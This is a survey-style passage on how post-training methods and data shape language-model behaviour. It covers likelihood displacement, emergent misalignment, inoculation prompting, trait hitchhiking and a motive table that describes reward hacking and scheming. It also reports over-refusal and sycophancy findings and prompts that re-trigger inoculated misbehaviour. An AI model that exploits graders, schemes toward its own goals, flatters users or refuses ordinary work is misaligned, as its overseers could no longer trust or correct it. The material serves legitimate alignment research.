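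A simplified model with one feature shows how this happens. The feature measures agreement, and its value is −1.5 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Each word's logit is its value multiplied by an internal activation that training can change. Raising the activation by 2 changes the three logits by −3, −2 and 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains far more. If "No" starts at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, they end at about 13%, 86% and 0.3%. The cause is the same as in Song and colleagues' three-response example, and here the response that gains probability means the opposite of the preferred one.

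Razin and colleagues derive a score that flags risky pairs. For each response, they add up the network's internal vectors over its tokens, giving $H^+$ for the preferred response and $H^-$ for the rejected one. The score is

$$H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the network represents the two responses more similarly, and displacement is more likely.

The problem also affects safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training moved probability from the preferred responses, which were refusals, to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term that directly raises the preferred response's probability.

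Displacement may also have had a small effect in the survey experiment. On covered questions, the models gave an answer that matched neither group 2.3% of the time after SFT and DPO, compared with 0.2% after SFT alone, although the training data in both cases contained only the two groups' answers. Liu and colleagues did not test the cause of this difference.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay nearby

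When many policies would earn full reward, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training keeps only the correct samples and fits the policy to them, it will give the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Of all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, 0.92. SFT on a dataset that contains only the rarer correct answer would also produce a policy that is always correct, but its divergence would be 2.30.

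This calculation is idealized. In a simple policy with a separate logit for each answer, ordinary policy-gradient steps raise the logit of the more common correct answer faster, so the ratio would rise above 3 to 1.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use, starting both from Qwen 2.5 3B. GRPO rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models lost less of their scores on unrelated tests than the SFT models did. How far a model diverged from the starting model on the new task predicted how much it forgot ($R^2=0.71$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

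A smaller experiment separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the answers it trains on. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to identify whether a pictured digit was even or odd, counting any digit of the same parity as correct. They then calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting state. SFT on those labels preserved more of the network's earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning preserved about as much as reinforcement learning itself. So SFT ordinarily causes more forgetting because its examples usually come from a source other than the model being trained, not because imitation itself erases earlier abilities.

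They also tested a version of reinforcement learning that trains only on correct samples. Like GRPO, it changed the model less than methods that used fixed data, so penalties for wrong answers do not explain why the policy stays close to the starting model.

These tests concern skills, so applying their results to values is an extrapolation. If the reward doesn't depend on a value, a policy that stays close to its starting point will probably keep most of that value. But Lu and colleagues' models lost refusals during GRPO training on arithmetic, and Murthy and colleagues' Qwen and Llama policies ended up with about the same projected balance between honesty and kindness as each other after PPO. A policy that changes little on average can still change a lot in a particular behaviour, especially when the reward bears on that behaviour.

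### The loss, the settings or the data

Neither of the two opinion studies fully isolates the effect of the loss. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of DPO's larger drift. They also found that PPO drifted more with a weaker KL penalty, so settings matter even within a single method.

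Slow learning can't fully explain why a balanced DPO stage preserves an existing preference in the survey experiment. At the same learning rate, DPO on a 70% majority raised Llama's agreement score on the education questions from 0.42 to 0.97. DPO can evidently move the model when the data favour one side, and its loss helps explain why the model doesn't move when the data are balanced. DPO and GRPO also used the same learning rate in this experiment, although the same rate need not suit both. The two methods still differed in more than their loss, because DPO's pairs had fixed labels, while GRPO drew a new target each time it used a prompt.

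Liu and colleagues' models apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as, or instead of, certain opinions. When the same options were listed in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture reversed too in most cases. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, much more after DPO or GRPO than after SFT alone. The study is therefore better evidence about how the objectives treat a majority in the data than about lasting political views. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this problem by using free-form answers, but the learning rates in their study differ more between methods.

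Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with the settings more thoroughly. They trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. The same design would work for opinions. Researchers could train models with each method at several learning rates, then compare those that had moved equally far from the starting model, using free-form questions that can't be answered with an option number.

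## The mixture of training data

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or writing code. The choice of datasets affects which policy training produces, even when the base model, objective and settings are fixed. The proportions of opinions in the datasets explain only part of this effect.

Adding data can rule out a policy that fitted the existing data. Suppose a dataset contains 250 questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" Each question has a false premise, and each answer rejects it. The model could fit these examples by rejecting false premises or by rejecting any question in that form. A few questions with true premises and ordinary answers would contradict the second rule. Baines and colleagues' 164 conflicting examples had this kind of effect.

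Accidental regularities can make an unintended policy easy to learn. In this example, nobody intended the form of the question to lead to a rejection, but one dataset happened to contain all the questions in that form. A network can probably detect a familiar phrase more easily than a false claim about history.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this habit in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released all its training data. They call the general problem chunky post-training because the data come in separate chunks whose combined effect nobody may have checked. They built two tools, SURF to find unintended behaviours and TURF to trace them to the data.

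SURF starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of possible prompt features, such as being in Russian. It draws up to five features, has a language model write a prompt with all of them, and sends the prompt to the model under test. A judge, also a language model, scores the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Features of the highest-scoring prompts become more likely to be drawn in the next round. A typical run has up to 20 rounds of 360 prompts each. SURF needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

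TURF needs access to the training data. A language model first lists ten features of each prompt and each response in it, and TURF sorts the prompt features into 25,000 groups. For a failed response, a judge picks the features that make it a failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data and counts how often each group of prompt features occurs alongside them. For instance, Tülu 3 tends to answer in code when a prompt uses elaborate words. Of the 1,000 matches for this behaviour, 831 came with formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

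Such counts show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues retrained models to test whether the data causes the habit of rejecting invention questions. Tülu 3's SFT mixture has about 940,000 examples. One of its datasets, CoCoNot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge users' mistakes, and about 250 of them are questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejected true premises. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

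They then varied the number of false-premise questions in the mixture and the number of true-premise questions they added in the same form. Using fewer false-premise questions or more true-premise ones reduced the wrong rejections. Removing the rest of CoCoNot also reduced them, so the wrong rejections depended on more than the 250 questions. Every model still rejected over 90% of false attributions, so a test with only false premises would not have revealed the difference.

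Those 250 questions make up less than 0.03% of the mixture. Even such a small share can evidently do harm if few other examples cover the same kind of prompt.

Later training and larger models don't reliably remove such habits. Murray and colleagues measured several of them after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some grew stronger and others weaker, with no pattern for predicting which, but they generally persisted. They also appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

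These habits can also affect benchmark scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Many of that dataset's responses use a Python algebra library, which the finished model cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their content, the model used the library 50% more often and made up the library's output. Its accuracy fell, even after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

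### The leading models of late 2025

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on models that were current at the end of 2025 but have since been replaced. They searched for five behaviours where they don't belong: writing code, coldly analysing a problem when the user is in distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user, and refusing. The table shows what percentage of the 75 prompts from each search produced a clear failure.

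| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Cold analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These numbers show how easily SURF found each kind of failure. They are not failure rates in ordinary use, because SURF searches for failures and keeps the worst. Tülu 3's numbers may also be high partly because the list of prompt features came from its own training data.

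The failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 responses to each version. The models generally still failed tens of percent of the time, except on prompts from the mathematics searches. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that its chat products use, made the Claude models fail much less often.

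One failure of Haiku 4.5 shows how narrow a trigger can be. The model said that simple sums such as 2+5=7 were incorrect, then gave the same sum as the correction. It did so in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" An accidental regularity in the training data could explain this, but Anthropic has not released the data, so Murray and colleagues couldn't trace it as they did for Tülu 3.

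### A narrow lesson and a broad one

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one field can make it give harmful answers in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident while fine-tuning on insecure code, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Later studies produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

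At least two policies fit the training data in these experiments. One gives bad medical advice and otherwise behaves as before, and the other gives bad advice on everything. Both can have the same loss on the medical examples, so something other than that loss must explain why training tends towards the broad policy.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions and found the broad one much easier to reach. Loosely, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to lower the loss, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

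A simplified model with two weights shows why the broad solution can be more efficient. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer start at −4 (a 2% chance) for every question, and training has to raise them to 4 (a 98% chance) for medical questions. One weight affects all questions and the other affects only medical ones. Training could raise the medical weight alone by 8, or raise both weights by 4, which is a smaller total change of $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\approx5.7$. Gradient descent raises both equally because they have the same gradient. This also raises the log-odds to 0 for all other questions, so the model answers half of them harmfully.

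Adding harmless answers to other questions, which a narrow dataset lacks, would rule this out because the shared weight would have to return to about zero.

### How far the lesson spreads

A real network has more than one shared weight, so fine-tuning should change its answers to some questions more than others. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve combinations of model and harmful dataset. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts.

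After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The correlation would be weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. A language model scored the harmfulness, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings.

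The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote chat examples as code and insecure code as advice. For example, a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became a function that returned that statement. On the usual test questions, which resemble requests for advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average.

These results count against the idea that harmful data simply switch a model to an evil character. When a model was prompted to act evil, it became harmful, but its harmfulness was unrelated to distance. The internal changes also differed between datasets. In one Olmo model, the misalignment directions researchers extracted after training on medical advice and after training on financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code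 direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

Accidental regularities in training data can also mislead researchers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful and sound financial advice. At first, 40 sound examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and further training on harmful advice barely brought it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful advice could misalign the model again.

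### Changing the learning schedule

If the broad solution is only one of several that fit, training the model differently might lead to a narrower one. Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps rises and falls. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 schedules, according to their conference abstract.

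They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better broad alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in alignment. The largest gap was 16 points out of 100 on 24 test questions, but most of it was probably noise, because it was only 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. On those 320 questions, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that learned the financial examples better were generally more misaligned elsewhere.

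This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that training reaches the broad solution more easily, but it doesn't show that the data rule out the narrow solution. All 29 runs used the same starting model and the same dataset, and none of the schedules added information about how to answer other questions. The runs may share an inductive bias, as the reward models that favoured lists seem to have done.

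Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer harmfully, using only the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning. These activations explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores. Activations from the pretrained model and from its instruction-tuned version both worked. The starting model therefore affects where the misalignment appears, but it doesn't determine everything, because different harmful datasets produced different patterns across questions.

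Some of the change may come from something other than harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues made two datasets from a chemistry forum, one with the highest-voted answer to each question and one with the lowest-voted. Training on the low-voted answers caused more broad misalignment, but training on the high-voted ones also caused some. One possible reason is that training on any narrow dataset partly erases earlier safety training. This would also fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on harmless instruction data made models fulfil more unsafe requests.

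Nearly all the evidence so far in this section comes from SFT rather than preference pairs. The studies of emergent misalignment trained models to imitate harmful responses, and Murray and colleagues traced behaviours only to SFT data. Pairs might behave differently, because a feature that both responses share can't explain why one was preferred, so the regularities to look for would be in how the two responses differ. If the preferred response to every invention question challenged the premise and the rejected one accepted it, DPO could presumably teach the same habit as SFT did, but these studies don't test that.

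### Requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

Developers sometimes have data that teach something useful along with something harmful. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the harmful behaviour, such as "You write insecure code", to each training prompt. Developers then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already makes the harmful behaviour more likely during training, fitting the examples requires less change to what the model does by default. In the two-weight example, if the instruction alone raised the log-odds from −4 to 4, the harmful examples would change the weights only slightly.

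Two papers introduced the method under the same name in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the exact wording matters. For models trained on insecure code, instructions that mentioned "malice" prevented emergent misalignment almost completely, while those that mentioned being "evil" worked less well.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. Across four settings, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction later worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In one setting, however, three instructions made the model very sycophantic but did little to stop it from learning sycophancy.

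The rule can also be hard to apply, because a model with safety training may refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, before training, its instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice or broader misalignment. Telling the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

The larger problem is that inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that they could become misaligned again when the prompt said "You write secure code", the opposite of the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain this. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, prompts brought back the unwanted behaviour more strongly when they produced internal states closer to those of the inoculated training prompts. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. The result is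 only a correlation, but it suggests that searching for prompts that read like the original instruction would miss some triggers.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a remedy that changes the mixture so that only examples containing the unwanted behaviour carry the instruction. Clean examples get other prompts, including unrelated statements and negations of the instruction. These examples contradict the rule that any unusual prompt calls for the behaviour, and the paper reports that fewer prompts then trigger it.

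### Explaining the behaviour before fine-tuning

Another approach supplies the explanation earlier, in midtraining documents. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token for a "quarantine" context. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model, on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems give unsafe answers in that context and behave normally elsewhere. The documents also explained why. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

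The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a control that had the same fine-tuning prompts but no documents. On six broader tests, it gave misaligned answers an average of 17% of the time, compared with 41% for the control. The quarantine label alone had no such effect, so the documents were necessary. Models also kept harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

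However, the result did not carry over reliably to versions of Nemotron with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the training prompts brought back some misalignment even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, led to less risky advice, about as little broad misalignment, and better retention of the harmless features. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that a token with no earlier meaning would make a firmer boundary than an ordinary sentence.

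Most work on midtraining aims to explain good behaviour instead of containing bad behaviour. In 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues introduced model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents describing the values behind the behaviour that fine-tuning later demonstrates. Baines and colleagues reproduced it on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which behaved badly in 67% of cases on a test of AI agents. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 good examples reduced this to 44%, and training on the documents before the same fine-tuning reduced it to 6%.

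This large gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. With 2% bad examples, the rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. With 20%, it was back to 67% even with the documents. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

A better score after midtraining doesn't prove that the documents changed what the model learned from fine-tuning, because the documents may have affected behaviour directly. Baines and colleagues separate the two effects with four models. Let $T_{11}$ be the strength of a trait after both documents and fine-tuning, $T_{10}$ after documents alone, $T_{01}$ after fine-tuning alone, and $T_{00}$ after neither. The part that depends on the combination is

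$$T_{11}-T_{10}-T_{01}+T_{00}$$

They applied this to an experiment in which fine-tuning taught models to like cream cheese, while the documents linked that taste to either affordability or America. If the documents affect what models learn from fine-tuning, learning to like cream cheese should strengthen whichever value the documents linked to it. Across six models and two values, the combined effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The model with the strongest effect for affordability had no clear effect for America, and the reverse was true of another model. The documents can therefore influence how fine-tuning generalizes, but not reliably at this scale.

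The charter experiments, in which documents described dispatchers who follow fair rules, raise a further doubt about how much explanation alone can do. Many of those documents contained worked examples, including examples of two clauses that fine-tuning left out. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, models followed the clauses less often. After the 2% of conflicting examples had turned the charter-trained model towards profit, it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

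OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested midtraining under conditions closer to those of a commercial reasoning model. Researchers trained copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories, either about AI systems that behave well or about ones that behave badly. All copies then had the same reasoning training and no safety training.

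On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the stories, the models differed in the expected order, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In realistic conversations, the two kinds of story mostly led to similar scores, and both led to scores at least as high as training without stories. On one conversation test, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour scored better than the one trained on stories of good behaviour. When the three models worked as agents, their average scores were about the same. The researchers suggest that any documents about misalignment may make the subject more salient to a model, which helps it learn good behaviour later.

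These results don't rule out richer explanations, since OpenAI tried only one set of stories. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash principles along with the reasons for them. They report that fine-tuning on conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations, so even there the conversations mattered as well as the documents.

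### General data as a regularizer

Developers can also limit what a small dataset teaches by training on general data at the same time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, treat the general data as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps training from fitting accidents of the small dataset. At each step, the small target dataset gives a preferred direction $\hat g_\star$ for changing the weights, and a batch of general data determines a set $U$ of allowed directions. The method takes the allowed direction closest to the preferred one:

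$$u=\arg\min_{v\in U}\lVert v-\hat g_\star\rVert^2$$

Suppose the target data favour changing two weights by (3, 4), but the general data support changes only to the first weight. If training is limited to changes the general data support, the closest allowed change is (3, 0). This limit removes an error if the 4 arose only because there were few target examples, but it prevents the model from learning the target behaviour if that behaviour required the 4. Allowing changes in more directions makes it less likely that training excludes a necessary change, but more likely that it includes an accidental one.

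Hu and colleagues' new methods lie between ordinary training on the target data, which allows every direction, and ordinary training on the general data, which allows only one. They improved performance in SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The gains were largest where the general and target data differed most, and ordinary training remained competitive where the two were similar. The experiments measured task performance, so it is still unknown whether the methods would also preserve a model's values.

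For values, the general data would have to relate to the behaviour in question. In the two-weight example, harmless answers outside medicine correct the shared weight because they show the model what to do there. Liu and colleagues' general-knowledge examples were unrelated to the survey opinions and did not stop SFT from exaggerating the majority. Baines and colleagues had a similar result with an invented programming language. They mixed 10% general chat into fine-tuning that demonstrated four of the language's eight rules, and the models still came to follow the other four less often.

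General data can also introduce regularities of their own. Tülu 3's mixture is broad, yet training on it still led the model to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding questions in the same form with true premises corrected the error, but developers would think to add them only after finding the failure.

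## How reinforcement learning spreads traits the reward does not ask for

Accidental regularities can mislead reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known example in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin in a simple video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward can't favour either policy, because both earn the same reward unless the coin is moved.

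The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The problem was that the training levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from running right. Moving the coin in some levels would make running right less rewarding. Even then, training may produce the wrong policy before it produces the right one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first wandered up and left, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and only later went straight to the cheese. The estimated complexity of its policy rose as its performance improved. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal, even though the cheese was placed at random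 in most episodes.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from over 100 training sequences, each made up of one or more tasks, in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features were one driver of what the agents did there.

### The change in a trait over one training step

Reinforcement learning makes some responses more probable and others less, so traits shared by the favoured responses spread too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking when the reward doesn't target the trait. They show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the exact size of the change in the trait.

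Let $P_t(x,a)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$ from a fixed test set and getting response $a$ from the model at step $t$. Let $s(x,a)$ be the trait score of that response, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score, $\mathbb{E}[s]$. A training step multiplies the probability of each prompt and response by some factor $\omega=P_{t+1}/P_t$, so the new average is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, still averaging over the old probabilities. The new probabilities must sum to one, which means $\mathbb{E}[\omega]=1$, and therefore

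$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

A trait becomes more common when the responses that have it gain probability on average. The derivation assumes only that any response possible after a training step was also possible before it.

Suppose a model can give four responses to a question, the reward depends only on correctness, and one training step raises the share of correct responses from 40% to 60%:

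| Response | Before | Factor ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 30% | 1.5 | 45% |
| Correct, disagrees | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 20% | 0.67 | 13.3% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 0.67 | 26.7% |

Agreement rises from 50% to 58.3%, although the reward does not measure it. The covariance is $0.583-1\times0.5=0.083$, which matches the 8.3-point rise. Agreement spreads because three quarters of the correct responses agree with the user and only a third of the wrong ones do. If half of each group had agreed, the covariance would be zero and agreement would have stayed at 50%.

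The equation needs a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, if the score of a given response can change during training. This term is zero for traits of the output, because a text that flatters the user does so whichever model wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait that researchers read from a model's internal activity, because training can change how the model represents that trait.

### Hints that are sometimes right

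Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, using arithmetic questions with four possible answers. In five training conditions, each prompt included a user's guess, such as "My guess is B," which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A control condition had no guesses. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whatever the user had guessed. Each condition had three seeds and 100 updates, with eight responses to each of 16 new questions per update.

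To measure sycophancy, they showed the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, the rate of following wrong hints ended near zero. The sum of the estimated covariances was within 0.033 of the measured change in this rate in every condition.

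Here a correct reward produced a bad habit, but the habit isn't quite a passenger, because it earned reward during training, as running right did in the coin game. The model had to answer without working out the sum. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and copying a hint that is right half the time doubles that. Shared weights then carried the habit over to test questions where it never helped. The same reasoning explains the 25% condition, in which copying hints does no better than guessing.

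A simulation by Soubki and colleagues comes closer to true hitchhiking. It has 512 prompts, each with 16 possible responses. Each response has a hidden quality that determines its chance of reward. A separate trait is more common among high-quality responses but has no effect on the reward. The trait spread as training favoured high-quality responses, and it declined when the researchers made it more common among low-quality responses instead.

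They also tracked 15 features of the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B while training it on school mathematics problems. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, but accuracy kept improving afterward, so the starting correlation predicted the direction of the change better than its size. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, to keep the second term of the equation at zero. They say this may be impractical in realistic training.

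The estimated changes in these features had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. This is partly expected, because the equation is true by definition for a fixed trait. The experiments tested whether a modest number of sampled responses can estimate the covariance well. The estimate also requires the updated model, so it can explain a change afterward but not predict it, as Soubki and colleagues note.

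### Forecasting from the starting model

A forecast needs a further assumption about how rewards change probabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, takes one from population genetics. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of responses, and their average advantage, meaning how far their reward lies above the group average after scaling, is $\bar A$. In GRPO, the behaviour's log-weight then rises by $\kappa\eta\,\pi\bar A$ per batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Responses without the behaviour lose weight in the same way, because advantages average to zero. If $g$ is the gap in average advantage between responses with and without the behaviour, its log-odds $L$ change at the rate

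$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all responses and 0.0099 for one that appears in 1% of them. With the same advantage, the rarer behaviour's log-odds therefore initially rise about 25 times more slowly. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes roughly ten times as long to become common as one that starts at 1%.

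The report compares such forecasts with 318 post-training runs. A behaviour's frequency after SFT helped predict its final frequency, but reinforcement learning could change it greatly. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward improved the forecasts, which also accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall when developers changed the reward function.

A smooth formula like this describes averages, but a rare behaviour may never appear among the sampled responses. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this in a game where an agent has to change its approach after it fails, which goes against its initial habit. If training produced too few groups of samples containing a success, the agent kept its old habit. Above a threshold number of such groups, it learned to switch and applied the lesson across different rules. More training, repeated problems, or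 continuing the same run could bring it above the threshold. The paper tests only GRPO, and the training could not be repeated on OLMo-3-7B because that model didn't yet play whole games reliably.

### From traits to motives

The same reasoning applies to the causes of behaviour inside a model. In what alignment researchers call the "behavioral selection model", a pattern inside the network gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns reward. A motive, in this sense, is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. The word is a summary of what the model does, and it doesn't imply that the model has feelings or one consistent goal.

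Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Very different motives could lead to high reward:

| Motive | Why it earns reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the developers intended | Working code usually passes the tests | As intended |
| Getting a high reward | The agent looks for whatever the grader accepts | Exploits grading errors, and is hard to predict where nobody grades |
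| A long-term goal of its own | Scoring well leads developers to deploy the agent | Seeks power that would serve the goal |
| A bundle of habits | Each habit suits one kind of task | Depends on which habits new situations set off |

Researchers call the third row scheming. If the tests and the reward model were perfect, all of these motives would earn the same reward. If some tests are wrong, the intended motive earns slightly less than the others, because an honest agent won't write bad code to pass a faulty test.

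In this framework, the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the reward, because the starting model makes some motives more likely than others before reinforcement learning begins. Developers also affect the outcome by testing finished models and retraining those that misbehave. This works better on an agent that openly chases reward than on a schemer that recognizes the test. Later work on the framework adds that a motive can come to dominate because its results improve faster with practice.

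The framework organizes arguments but doesn't yet give probabilities. It also treats training as if every motive kept competing throughout. For example, if the penalties for clumsy cheating come early, a model may stop trying to cheat and never find the subtler version that would have been rewarded.

### Why the starting probabilities matter so much

The research group Geodesic uses a small mathematical model to show how the starting probabilities of equally rewarded actions can determine which one training favors. Each action has a logit, which training raises at a rate equal to the action's probability multiplied by its advantage. Two actions with the same reward always have the same advantage, so the more probable one's logit rises faster, which makes that action more probable still. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

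Suppose an agent initially takes one successful action 6% of the time and another 4% of the time, and fails the other 90%. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the two actions' probabilities are 73.5% and 16.5% when the agent's success rate reaches 90%, and 91.5% and 7.5% when it reaches 99%. Their ratio grows from 1.5 to about 12, even though both actions earn the same reward. The exact solution with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 1.5.

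In another version of the model, the two actions stand for two motives, one that succeeds both in training and elsewhere and one that succeeds only in training. Geodesic varied which motive was more common at the start. Only the runs in which the better motive started out more common did well outside training, but the training reward did not distinguish them from the others, because the success rate rose in the same way in every run.

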